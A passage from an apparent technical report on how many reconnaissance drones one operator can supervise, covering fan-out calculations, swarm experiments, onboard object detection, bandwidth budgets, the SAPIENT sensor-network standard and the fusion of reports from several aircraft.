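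An average wait of 30 seconds, which is realistic for the eight-aircraft search, cuts the illustrative fan-out from eleven to six. With these neglect and interaction times, eight aircraft ask for help about every 41 seconds, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. No aircraft would have to wait if the requests came at regular intervals, but if they come at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 33 seconds, even if the operator notices every request immediately. An aircraft that circles for 30 seconds could have searched another 0.3 square kilometres in that time.

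Counting all the time an aircraft waits in the queue as lost is cautious, because the operator is helping another aircraft in the meantime. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit that allows for human limitations, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles one person can control.

The original equation also assumes that the operator can work without a pause. Several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the illustrative search, an aircraft that gets help at once takes up 30 seconds of the operator's time in every 330, or about 9 per cent. Seven aircraft take up 64 per cent, and eight take up 73 per cent.

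| Assumption | Calculation (illustrative) | Aircraft | Can one person manage eight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator responds at once and never pauses | 300 / 30 + 1 | 11 | Yes |
| Each aircraft waits 30 seconds on average | 300 / (30 + 30) + 1 | 6 | No |
| The operator is busy for at most 70 per cent of the time | 0.7 × (300 + 30) / 30 = 7.7 | 7 | No, but only just |

With eight aircraft, the operator could get back under 70 per cent by letting some wait, since a waiting aircraft makes no new requests, but the search would take longer. Making the aircraft more independent would be better. If each could fly unaided for seven minutes instead of five, eight aircraft would pass all three tests. These times cover only keeping the aircraft on task, and checking what they have found takes up more of the operator's time.

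### An experiment with four aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment with twelve people. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers, and nine had some pilot experience, but none had operated military drones. After up to two hours of training, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a strike mission against air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes by themselves. The operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, approve the use of weapons in most versions of the test, and answer questions from a simulated superior.

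Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with thirteen. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these events came closer together than they would on a real mission.

The researchers gave people different amounts of help with the schedule. Three people had a text table of deadlines and arrival times, and three had the same information as a coloured timeline. Another three had the timeline plus software that recommended changes. For the last three, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

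Including the measured waits lowered the predicted capacity for the busier sessions by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help. Lost situation awareness accounted for most of the waiting, with a share of 63 per cent in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. On average, it caused 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds while the operator worked on a problem. Typically, an operator forgot to use an aircraft's weapons and left it circling, or let an aircraft fly into a danger area without trying to redirect it.

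When an aircraft needed help and the operator wasn't doing anything, the researchers counted the time as lost awareness. The operator may have been thinking for some of that time, but the gap between 264 seconds and 35 is too large for this to change the main result.

#### Why the recommendations backfired

The recommending software was supposed to prevent queues. It predicted when several aircraft would need the operator at once, highlighted those times and suggested moving a deadline. Following a suggestion removed one clash but sometimes created another. When operators had nothing urgent to do, they fixated on removing the predicted clashes and lost track of what the aircraft were currently doing. Several difficult changes of plan then accumulated late in the busier sessions.

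Aircraft spent as long in queues when operators had this software as when they had only the text table. The researchers concluded that people using the software could not effectively control even their four aircraft. A search planner that keeps suggesting slightly better ways to divide the area could distract an operator in the same way.

The software with the 30-second veto did best, but even with it the predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent. It shortened each interaction by taking over the routine weapons commands. Operators still had to judge whether each action was appropriate, steer aircraft away from new threats and get them to their targets on time. Even with the routine work automated, they failed to notice some aircraft that needed help.

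With only three people per version, one inattentive participant could change the ranking. The differences in lost awareness across all four versions were not statistically significant, although the recommending and veto versions differed significantly in the busier sessions. Extra changes of plan had a much clearer effect, increasing lost awareness. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unexpected events reduce an operator's capacity than that a veto works better than recommendations. The figures of 36 and 67 per cent should not be applied directly to a reconnaissance system.

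### A hundred vehicles at Fort Campbell

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. On 16 November 2021, during the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme at Fort Campbell, one operator sent out 103 different air and ground vehicles, some of them simulated. The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, used a virtual-reality station that Walker and colleagues had built.

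The researchers estimated the operator's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. They collected 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, with two people taking turns as operator. About 3 per cent of the estimates crossed the threshold for overload. Eight of the twelve shifts had at least one of these, and they clustered when the pressure was high. The share was 16 per cent during a visit on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles as possible in action.

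The longest continuous overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, after most of the visitors had left, when the operator was trying to find out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Repeated network failures caused the longest overload of the whole exercise, 4 minutes 15 seconds, the next day, when the operator was trying to send orders to just 30 simulated vehicles, compared with a hundred vehicles the day before.

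In the eight-aircraft search, with a neglect time of 300 seconds, about five aircraft would need help during an overload of 3 minutes 35 seconds. All five would have to wait if the operator could not respond.

#### How one order reaches many vehicles

Cummings and Mitchell's equation applies to vehicles that work independently and need help one at a time. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, state this assumption for their own, more detailed model, which leaves out orders to groups. The OFFSET operators mostly gave orders to groups, by launching plans prepared before the mission or by calling plays.

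By the same equation, if one 30-second order directs ten aircraft, the interaction time is only three seconds per aircraft, and the fan-out rises from 11 to 101. But this works only while all ten need the same thing. If one request in ten concerns a single aircraft and takes the full 30 seconds, the average interaction time rises to 5.7 seconds and the fan-out drops to 53. If half the requests are individual, the fan-out is 19. These figures are illustrative and leave out waiting, but they show that even a few individual requests sharply reduce the gain from group orders.

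*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, by the other OFFSET team, describes the same effect in terms of the operator's total effort. When robots work independently, effort grows in proportion to their number. It can grow faster when they need careful coordination, such as when two robots push a box and the operator has to keep switching between them to hold it straight. If software turns one order into tasks for the whole group, effort can stay almost constant as robots are added. At Fort Campbell, one user of this team's system controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

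The operators' accounts support this explanation. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to keep picking them by hand. At one point they had to select only the simulated aircraft from a mixed group, knowing that a mistake could endanger people standing near the real ones. Either operator could send out dozens of vehicles with a prepared plan, but choosing a few individual ones was slow and took their full attention.

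#### What the two studies measured

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long aircraft waited, whereas Adams and colleagues measured how hard the operator was working. An operator can have a comfortable workload while many vehicles stand idle. On 16 November, vehicles blocked one another over the launch area, and simulated enemies soon disabled many others. The figure of 103 includes every vehicle the operator sent out, so it would be lower under Olsen and Wood's fan-out measure, which includes only the robots working at any one moment.

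The workload estimates also have gaps, so the 3 per cent figure is rough. The operator's headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, even though they expected it to be one of the main demands. Instead, they used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. They also found errors in the other direction, because stress raised the operators' heart rate and breathing rate and made the job seem more physically demanding than it was.

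Recognising objects was much easier than in real reconnaissance. The vehicles looked for printed tags that their software could easily read and identify, so the operator did not have to decide whether a dark shape under a tree was a truck. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could raise the workload, and that even a few live video feeds would add to it. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video not very useful outdoors because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact.

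Both operators had also helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, whereas Cummings and Mitchell's participants had at most two hours' training. The OFFSET result shows that an expert can send out and direct a hundred vehicles when the software recognises objects reliably and mostly handles the vehicles in groups, but a newly trained soldier who also had to judge ambiguous images might not be able to do the same.

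#### The people around the single operator

A team member told the OFFSET operator which plans and plays to use. Another ran the computer that passed orders to the vehicles, while others watched for safety and changed batteries. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes per battery, so the team changed batteries throughout the longer shifts. Both operators said talking to colleagues added to their workload, particularly when someone switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

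The other OFFSET team has five roles, from commander to field support staff, which share much of the work that the fan-out equation counts as interaction. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the operator can ask the health engineer to investigate errors or take command of individual robots. Handing off these slow exceptions lets the operator keep giving orders to whole groups. Counting the commander and the health engineer along with the operator would reduce the figure of 174 vehicles per operator to 58 per person, and counting the support staff would reduce it further.

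An operator supervising eight aircraft may have plenty of time left if an engineer can handle faults and an analyst can handle doubtful pictures. If the operator has to do all three jobs, the interaction time is probably closer to 30 seconds than to three seconds.

### When the number of aircraft changes

Aircraft fail or leave to refuel during a mission, so an operator who starts with eight may soon have six and later eight again. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect people watching a group of drones. They recruited 34 people online for two studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their own workload from 1 to 7.

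In the first study, 16 people watched clips of groups of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the number had not changed, people rated their workload the same or higher after a small reduction and the same or lower after a small increase. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. The researchers suggest that some of the strain of watching a larger group carries over, while a gradual increase gives people time to adjust.

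The second study had 18 participants and used groups of 8 to 24 drones, with changes in group size of up to 16. Changes of four drones still produced a similar pattern, though it was weaker for reductions. With changes of eight or more, the effect on workload disappeared. The researchers think this is because a large change makes people start afresh. These large changes did affect accuracy, which fell after increases and improved after reductions. Some participants described sudden increases as stressful or said they had panicked.

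If one of the eight search aircraft drops out, the operator may therefore find the remaining seven more tiring at first than if the search had started with seven. Launching the aircraft two at a time instead of all at once might help. The researchers also suggest deliberately making large changes in the number of aircraft to clear the leftover strain, but in the illustrative search, withdrawing four healthy aircraft would halve the rate at which the group covers ground.

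The evidence is too thin to justify such a sacrifice. The differences in the first study were modest, and the clips were too short to show whether the strain lasts for seconds or for an hour. Participants only watched, whereas a real operator would also give orders and solve problems. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this and note that software could often report a missing drone automatically. The study mainly gives planners a reason to test operators with changing numbers of aircraft, since most experiments keep the number fixed.

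### Sharing the aircraft between two operators

A force could give each operator fewer aircraft than the most they can handle, leaving some of their time in reserve. On the last OFFSET shift with workload measurements, both operators worked at once and divided the area between them, using the building they were in as the boundary. Together they sent out 110 vehicles. The researchers could measure only one operator, who never became overloaded and said the arrangement had lowered their workload. The other felt busier than usual, and had to warn their colleague about possible conflicts and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. This was a single shift with repeated network trouble, so it shows the possible benefits and costs of sharing but not which are larger.

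In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied the question with simulated bomb-disposal robots and 48 people, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. In the simpler task, each individual or pair used six robots to search five buildings for bombs by following a coloured trace that grew stronger near a bomb. In the harder task, they also had eight robots that swept outdoor areas for mines. Both members of a pair saw the same map, could message each other and could give orders to any robot.

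In both tasks, people in pairs each controlled over 35 per cent fewer robots than people working alone. In the harder task, they also reported 36 per cent less mental activity and 27 per cent less time pressure. They answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander, which suggests they had attention to spare. Three-quarters of those working alone felt at least somewhat unsuccessful, while almost 69 per cent of those in pairs thought they had done at least satisfactorily.

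The benefit for the search itself was smaller. People working alone found an average of 28 mines in 20 minutes, and pairs found about 30 between them, so doubling the number of operators increased the mines found by only 9 per cent. Whetten and colleagues write that performance did not decline with the lower fan-out, which is true of the teams but not of the mines found per person. They attribute the small gain to the task, because most mines lay near the entrances to buildings and the rest were hard to find once people had cleared those. In the bomb search, which covered only five buildings, extra robots did little to speed up the work.

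Pairs did better when they divided up the work. The more unevenly they shared control of the minesweeping robots, the more mines they found (correlation 0.89). The researchers had not assigned roles, so more capable pairs may have been more likely to specialise. In the illustrative search, one operator could check what the aircraft had found while the other kept them on task.

The researchers then used a simulation to test how an operator's spare time might affect performance. In their model, a robot's performance rises while the operator deals with it and falls while the operator is elsewhere. An operator at full capacity returns to each robot only when its performance has fallen to the lowest acceptable level, while an operator with spare time can return earlier and keep performance well above that level. Simulated results were best when operators used only about half of their capacity.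 Two operators with five robots each did better than one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20 per cent to account for communication.

The exact figure of one half depends on the model, which leaves out mistakes and the time people need to switch between robots. More spare time would also do little for an aircraft that is already searching as well as it can. But the general point agrees with the research on the 70 per cent limit, and it shows why the maximum fan-out is a poor target, because at that number each vehicle only just gets enough attention.

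If two operators supervised four of the illustrative search aircraft each, each would be busy about 36 per cent of the time, not counting time spent checking alerts. Four aircraft per operator is also within all three earlier limits of eleven, six and seven. The force would need six operators a day instead of three but would keep almost all of the saving over two-person crews, and each operator would have far more time to examine what the aircraft found.

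## Processing sensor data on the aircraft to save bandwidth

Even with time to spare, an operator can examine only what the aircraft send to the ground. Sending eight continuous videos requires fast, steady radio links. In the illustrative search, onboard processing can cut the traffic to less than a hundredth of what the videos would need, because the aircraft send detection reports instead. But anything the onboard software misses may never reach the operator.

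### From a video frame to a detection report

Suppose one of the eight aircraft flies over a truck parked beside a wood. Its camera records 4K video (3,840 by 2,160 pixels). From 430 metres up, each frame covers an area of ground 500 metres wide and about 280 metres long, so each pixel covers a patch 13 centimetres across. A truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide takes up about 54 by 19 pixels, or roughly 1,000 of the more than eight million in the frame.

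*Architecture of an AI-Driven Optoelectronic ISR UAV System with Operator-Supervised Autonomy* (Adam, Popescu and Gonzalez, 2026) uses the Johnson criteria, rules of thumb for how much detail an observer needs, to choose cameras for a proposed reconnaissance drone. It allows one or two pixels across a target for detecting that something is there, and six to eight for recognising what it is.

The picture then goes to the detector, a neural network trained on labelled images to draw a box around each object, label its type and give a confidence between 0 and 1. Small networks usually take small pictures. The one in *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026), for example, takes 640 by 640 pixels. If the software shrinks the whole frame to this width, the truck is only three pixels wide, which is enough to notice it but not to recognise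 it.

The software can instead cut the frame into overlapping squares and search each one at full detail. The example frame needs 28 squares. The detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) takes 41 milliseconds per square on a small onboard computer, so it would search the whole frame in about 1.2 seconds. The aircraft flies 23 metres in that time, so the truck stays in view long enough for about twelve full searches.

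Searching twelve frames helps a great deal if the misses are independent. If blur or glare makes a detector miss a truck half the time, it would miss the truck in all twelve frames only about once in 4,000 passes. But a camouflage net that hides the truck in the first frame will probably hide it in the other eleven too.

Next, the software works out where the truck is. If the ground is flat, an object at an angle θ from the vertical lies at this distance from the point directly below the aircraft:

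d = h × tan θ

Here h is the aircraft's height. At the side of the frame, 30 degrees from the vertical, an error of one degree in the camera's direction shifts the truck's position on the map by about 10 metres. If the ground there is 30 metres higher than the software assumes, the position shifts by another 17 metres. Any error in the aircraft's position adds to these.

Delay can also cause an error in the truck's calculated location. In the flight tests described in *FlyPose* (2026), images reached the onboard computer about 300 milliseconds after the event they showed. With the same delay, the search aircraft would fly 6 metres before the computer received the image, so the software has to match each image with the aircraft's position when the camera took it.

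Tracking software then links the boxes in successive frames, so that twelve sightings of the truck become one track. If the tracking fails, the operator may receive reports of several trucks instead of one. The software can also hold back a report until confidence in the track is high enough. *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)* (Thomas, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) describes a radar that does this, typically reporting an object within a second.

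#### What the report contains

Thomas and colleagues' radar belongs to SAPIENT, a British design for sensor networks with a public message format. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) lists what a detection report may contain. The table applies the main fields to the truck.

| Content | Entry for the truck (illustrative) | Compulsory in SAPIENT? |
|---|---|---|
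| Time and sender | 10:07:24, aircraft 3 | Yes |
| Numbers for the report and the object | Report 412, object 17 | Yes |
| Position | Map coordinates | Yes |
| Likely error in the position | 15 metres | No |
| Confidence that the object is real | 0.8 | No |
| Type, with its probability | Heavy vehicle with more than two wheels, 0.7 | No |
| Speed and heading | Stationary | No |
| Activity and colour | Green | No |
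| Link to a picture | Address of a snapshot | No |

A valid report can omit both the type and the confidence because many simple sensors cannot supply them. An army that wants them for every sighting has to require the manufacturer to provide them.

The report leaves out anything the detector has no category for, such as fresh tyre marks leading past the truck into the wood or people unloading crates beside it. An image analyst could draw conclusions from either. Without a picture, the operator also cannot check that the object is a truck and not a farm trailer.

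### The bandwidth needed for eight aircraft

If each aircraft sends video at 5 megabits a second (Mbit/s), the eight together need 40 Mbit/s. Suppose instead that each tracks ten objects and sends 500 bytes a second about each one. With eight bits to a byte, the total is:

8 aircraft × 10 objects × 500 bytes × 8 bits = 320,000 bits a second

This is 320 kilobits a second (kbit/s), or 1/125 of the video's data rate. Allowing 500 bytes per report is reasonable because Marshall and colleagues' sample report is about 370 characters as plain text without spaces, and the binary version is smaller.

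Reports alone give the operator no images, so each aircraft might also send one 100-kilobyte snapshot a minute, which adds about 13 kbit/s. Live video uses far more bandwidth, as the table shows.

| What the eight aircraft send (illustrative) | Total | Compared with eight videos |
|---|---|---|
| Eight live videos | 40 Mbit/s | |
| Reports only | 0.32 Mbit/s | 125 times less |
| Reports and snapshots | 0.43 Mbit/s | 94 times less |
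| Reports, snapshots and one live video | 5.4 Mbit/s | 7 times less |
| Reports, snapshots and two live videos | 10.4 Mbit/s | 4 times less |
| Reports, snapshots and four live videos | 20.4 Mbit/s | 2 times less |
| Reports, snapshots and eight live videos | 40.4 Mbit/s | Slightly more |

One live video feed needs over fifteen times as much bandwidth as all the reports together. A minute of it contains as much data as 375 snapshots, so an operator who only wants to know whether an object is a truck should ask for a still picture. Video is worth the extra bandwidth when movement matters, for example to see whether a crew is preparing to leave.

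If the operator watches each aircraft live for six minutes in every hour, the video averages only 4 Mbit/s. But the link must handle peak demand, and requests for video are likely to cluster when several aircraft find something at once. Adam and colleagues' design uses separate radios for video and control messages, so a request for video cannot crowd out an order to the aircraft. However, the aircraft must carry a video radio even if it seldom uses it.

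The saving also shrinks as the aircraft tracks more objects, because each object adds reports while the data rate of video stays the same. Over a town, an aircraft tracking 100 vehicles would send 400 kbit/s of reports, and one tracking 1,250 would send as much data as a video. Reporting parked vehicles every ten seconds instead of every second would cut the data sent about them to a tenth.

### SAPIENT

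Dstl, the British defence laboratory, and several companies have developed SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology) since 2013. Each sensor processes its own data and sends the results to a central module, which merges them and selects what to show the operator. Sensors don't routinely send raw data, but the central module can retrieve a thumbnail picture of a detection to help the operator verify it. Marshall and colleagues' later version also permits streaming when a task requires it.

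The central module can also order a sensor to search an area for one type of object, look at a given spot, report more or less often, or raise or lower its detection threshold. A sensor that finds nothing at the spot replies "Nothing found".

Sensors also send regular status messages, ideally at least once a minute, which can mark areas the sensors cannot see into. These would be valuable in the eight-aircraft search, because an empty patch on the map could mean that an aircraft searched it and found nothing, or that a ridge blocked the view. The operator cannot tell which from the detection reports alone.

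#### The base-protection demonstration

The SAPIENT demonstration that Thomas and colleagues reported in 2016 used 13 ground sensors and no aircraft. Two steerable cameras, three thermal cameras, four radars and four laser scanners monitored the area around a fence while people acted as passers-by and intruders. The change log in Marshall and colleagues' document dates a demonstration to September 2015.

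In the most difficult scenario, attackers approached from both sides and disabled a radar, a laser scanner and a thermal camera. All three sensors reported the tampering. The central module then automatically turned a camera and another radar towards the gap, and occasionally turned them back to the entrance for a moment.

The researchers say that the system performed very well, but that "no performance metrics were sought or gathered". The demonstration therefore showed that sensors from different makers could work together by exchanging short messages, but not how many intruders they would miss.

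The results also do not transfer directly to a drone. Most of the sensors stayed in one place, and many video analysis programs find objects by comparing each picture with a fixed background, which a moving aircraft does not have. The steerable cameras had a similar problem, so they used a pedestrian detector that could find people without a fixed background.

#### Later versions and NATO

In 2023, SAPIENT switched its messages from XML, a human-readable text format, to Protobuf, a compact binary format. In the official source, Marshall and colleagues expected this to make messages about 60 per cent smaller. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* reported this as a 60 per cent cut in the bandwidth that a SAPIENT network needs, which would be true only if the network carried only messages. If the illustrative reports shrank from 500 bytes to 200, the combined traffic from reports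 and snapshots would fall by 45 per cent. With one live video as well, total traffic would fall by less than 4 per cent.

The second version of the British standard, dated 31 March 2024, extended SAPIENT to explicitly cover sensors on moving platforms, according to *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard* (2024). The designers had planned for drones and other mobile sensors from the start. The new version also allowed networks to form a hierarchy, as military units do. For example, eight aircraft could report to one centre, which would pass its merged results to a higher headquarters.

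The UK Ministry of Defence uses SAPIENT as its standard for defending against drones, and most of the recent experience with it comes from that work. *Security breach averted*, a government case study, credits SAPIENT-compliant equipment with helping Dutch forces intercept unauthorised drones during the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. In April 2026, a counter-drone system with SAPIENT interfaces was used in an exercise in Romania with about 500 military personnel and specialists, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter.

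In late November 2026, the British government's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, still said that NATO "will be adopting" SAPIENT as the basis of a standardisation recommendation. Its standing with NATO therefore seems less settled than Defence Online (2026) suggested in August, when it wrote that NATO's adoption was making SAPIENT a de facto requirement in allied procurement. The planned recommendation would not bind members, and it concerns counter-drone systems. An army could use the same messages for reconnaissance aircraft but would not have to.

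### Measurements on aircraft hardware

Onboard computers are now fast enough for a search like the one in the example. The detector in *LAF-YOLOv10* processes 24 pictures a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and draws up to 11.4 watts. On the larger Jetson AGX Orin, it processes 65 pictures a second. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) gives power ranges of 7 to 15 watts for the smaller computer and 15 to 60 watts for the larger one. For example, if a small drone needs 200 watts to stay in the air, drawing another 11.4 watts shortens a 45-minute flight by about two and a half minutes.

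Faster detectors tend to be less accurate. Researchers usually measure accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and falls when it reports false ones. In the *LAF-YOLOv10* tests, two faster detectors, which processed 37 and 42 pictures a second, scored 2.9 and 4.4 points lower.

More accurate detection also uses more energy. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) compares detectors on a Jetson Orin NX limited to 10 watts. One detector scored 23.8 on a strict version of the accuracy score and used 0.23 joules per picture, while another scored 25.2 and used 0.41 joules. The reviewers calculated these energies from the power limit, so actual consumption may have been lower.

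The first of these detectors scored 37.6 on the more lenient version. The score averages over many confidence thresholds and usually over several types of object, so it is not the percentage of vehicles found. Someone planning a search has more use for the number of vehicles the detector misses at the threshold the aircraft uses, which mAP does not give.

#### Small and hidden objects

Small objects, crowded scenes and partly hidden objects remain difficult to detect, according to *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026). It finds that test results depend strongly on the sizes of the objects in the test. VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone images, has a much larger share of very small objects than another collection, AU-AIR, so a good score on AU-AIR may be a poor guide to how well a detector will work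 in a search from high up.

Researchers commonly call an object small if it covers fewer than 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. The truck in the example covers about 1,030 pixels and a car about half that, so most of what the search aircraft look for is near or below this limit.

The tests also differ from a real search. *Decoupling Ego-Motion* measured accuracy on a powerful desktop graphics card and speed on the small onboard computer. It scored each frame separately and did not measure tracking, so its results cannot show how often an aircraft would report a truck at least once while flying past.

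#### Delay and the amount of data

Published delays often cover only part of the chain. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) starts timing the detector once prepared images are in the computer's memory. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it leaves out the time taken by the camera and by preparing the images. If each image took 300 milliseconds to arrive, as in *FlyPose*, the camera link could take about seven times as long as the *LAF-YOLOv10* detector, which takes 41 milliseconds. In the illustrative search, the delay from camera to report would still be under two seconds, much less than the half-minute that an aircraft may wait for the operator.

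*Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) describes a flight test in which a drone detected objects onboard and sent the results to a ground station. The detector accepts descriptions in words, so an operator could add a new type of object without retraining it. But the drone sent the results through its video transmission module, so the test is better evidence that such a detector works on a drone than that it saves bandwidth.

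Satellites have an even stronger reason to process images on board, because each can contact a given ground station for only 10 to 15 minutes per pass. Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference*, designed a system that finds aircraft from a satellite weighing about 8 kilograms. Instead of gigabytes of images, it would send kilobytes of coordinates, times and confidence scores, along with a compressed image of each detection.

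The researchers tested the detector on existing images. It correctly identified 74 per cent of civil aircraft, 79 per cent of military aircraft and 82 per cent of helicopters. By their counts, it mistook about 2,300 of some 20,000 aircraft for background. It also found some aircraft that the people who labelled the images had missed, so human checkers would also have missed some.

The detector's speed of 25 to 30 pictures a second is a projection from runs on a graphics card on the ground. It had not yet been run on the two-watt chip chosen for the satellite, so its onboard speed and power use are still untested.

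In this design, the satellite immediately overwrites any frame in which the software finds nothing above its confidence threshold. People on the ground can therefore catch a false alarm by checking the picture sent with it, but if the software misses an aircraft, there may be no picture left to check.

### Misses, unfamiliar scenes and lost images

The eight-aircraft search has the same imbalance. The operator can check a false report by asking for a snapshot, but has no reason to ask for one when an aircraft misses a truck. Official guidance on SAPIENT acknowledges that onboard AI can produce false alarms and errors, and recommends merging reports from several sensors. Merging can help remove false reports, but it cannot reveal a truck that no aircraft reported.

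Detectors are more likely to fail on objects and places that were rare in their training images. In Delgado-Rosa and colleagues' original training set, only 14 per cent of the aircraft were helicopters, and the first version of the detector mistook 34 per cent of helicopters for background. The researchers then generated artificial pictures of helicopters over forests, coasts, deserts and airports. The detector's F1 score for helicopters, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both misses and false alarms, rose to 0.811, compared with 0.683 when they had only altered existing pictures. They still recommend retesting the detector whenever the area of interest changes.

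An army may have little time to update its detector. A detector trained on trucks in summer could perform badly after the first snow, and an opponent can change paint or netting overnight. Discarding images makes updating harder, because it loses the pictures of missed trucks that engineers need to improve the detector.

Losing the images also prevents people from answering questions that come up later. Suppose the commander asks the next day whether there was a bulldozer near the bridge. If the detector had no category for bulldozers, nobody can tell from the reports, though they could have from the video. On the day of the SAPIENT demonstration, nobody recorded the video from the steerable cameras or took screenshots of their results. Thomas and colleagues write that they therefore could not recreate for their paper what the cameras had done.

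#### Storing the video on board

The simplest remedy is to store the video on the aircraft. Half an hour at 5 Mbit/s takes up only about 1.1 gigabytes, and ten times that bitrate takes up about 11 gigabytes, either of which fits on an ordinary memory card. An auditor could also use the stored video to look for misses.

Getting the video to the ground is harder. Sending the smaller file over a spare 1 Mbit/s of radio capacity would take two and a half hours, so in practice the force would wait for the aircraft to land. Someone would then have to watch four hours of footage from the eight aircraft. If the operator knows where to look, a ten-second extract takes only 50 seconds to send. But the operator gets no alert from stored video, and if the aircraft crashes, the video is lost or the enemy may recover it.

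#### Sending background images

The aircraft could also send low-quality video continuously. At an illustrative 100 kbit/s each, eight videos would add 0.8 Mbit/s. This would nearly triple the traffic for reports and snapshots, but the total would still be far below 40 Mbit/s. An operator could see where each aircraft was and whether cloud was blocking its camera, but finding a truck would be much harder.

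Sharp still pictures would be more useful for this. In this example, each picture covers 280 metres of ground from front to back. The aircraft flies that far in 14 seconds, so one picture every 14 seconds is enough to show all the ground once. At one megabyte per picture, the eight aircraft together need 4.6 Mbit/s, slightly less than a single live video.

This would produce 34 pictures a minute, too many for the operator to study while supervising the aircraft. A computer on the ground could search them with a larger detection model. *Supporting UAVs with Edge Computing* (Janßen, Pfandzelter and colleagues, 2023) reviews 152 papers on passing a drone's computing work to nearby servers, half of them about image processing. The servers do not depend on the drone's battery and can run larger models, but a weak signal can cancel the benefit. Most of the reviewed research relied on theory and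 simulation, with few tests in real weather or radio conditions.

In the illustrative search, a detector on a ground computer could check each place again, independently of the onboard detector. But it would fail in the same places if both detectors were trained on similar images, and it would receive no data from an aircraft that had lost its link.

#### Lowering the detection threshold

A lower confidence threshold makes the aircraft report objects the detector is less sure about. Designers usually set the threshold at 50 per cent, according to Thomas and colleagues, but some SAPIENT sensors reported objects at confidences as low as 20 per cent and relied on the central module to suppress reports that other sensors contradicted.

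Radio capacity is seldom a good reason to set the threshold high. If a lower threshold doubled the number of objects reported by each aircraft in the example, the reports would still need only 640 kbit/s. Each new object could come with a small picture cut from the frame, perhaps 5 kilobytes, which is as much data as ten seconds of reports about it. A lower threshold strains the operator's attention more than the radio link, since a person or software has to sort out the extra false alarms.

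SAPIENT's central module can change a sensor's threshold during a mission, for example when an aircraft moves from open fields to a wood where vehicles are harder to recognise. But the new setting applies only to images the aircraft still stores or has not yet taken. If the aircraft has overwritten its earlier images, it must fly back and search again, and by then a truck that was there the first time may have left.

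## Combining reports from several aircraft into one picture

A truck parked near the edge of a block in the illustrative search may appear in reports from two or three aircraft. Fusing these reports into one track, with a single position, type and confidence figure, can locate the truck more precisely than any one aircraft could. But it can make weak evidence look strong, because the aircraft may be passing on the same information or making the same mistake.

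Eight aircraft searching separate blocks see most objects only once, so there is often nothing to combine. Their reports overlap when an object is near a boundary, when a vehicle drives into the next block, and when a second aircraft goes back for another look.

### Matching reports to objects

The software starts by converting all reports to the same time and map. Suppose aircraft 3 reports a truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour, and aircraft 4 reports a truck 20 seconds later. At that speed, the first truck would have moved about 200 metres, so the software has to predict its new position before comparing the two. It also has to allow for a larger error, since the driver may have braked or turned off.

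In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*, Ahmed and Frémont (2026) simulated three drones and a surface vessel tracking five floating containers. Each drone uses an estimate of its own position to convert a container's position from camera coordinates to a shared map, so an error in that estimate affects every object the drone reports. If one search aircraft's position estimate has drifted 200 metres without satellite navigation, the map may show two trucks where there is one.

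Next, the software decides whether a report belongs to an existing track. A fixed limit of, say, 50 metres would be too strict for an imprecise sensor and too loose for a precise one. Ahmed and Frémont's drones use a standard test called gating, which compares the gap between report and track with the error expected in it:

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

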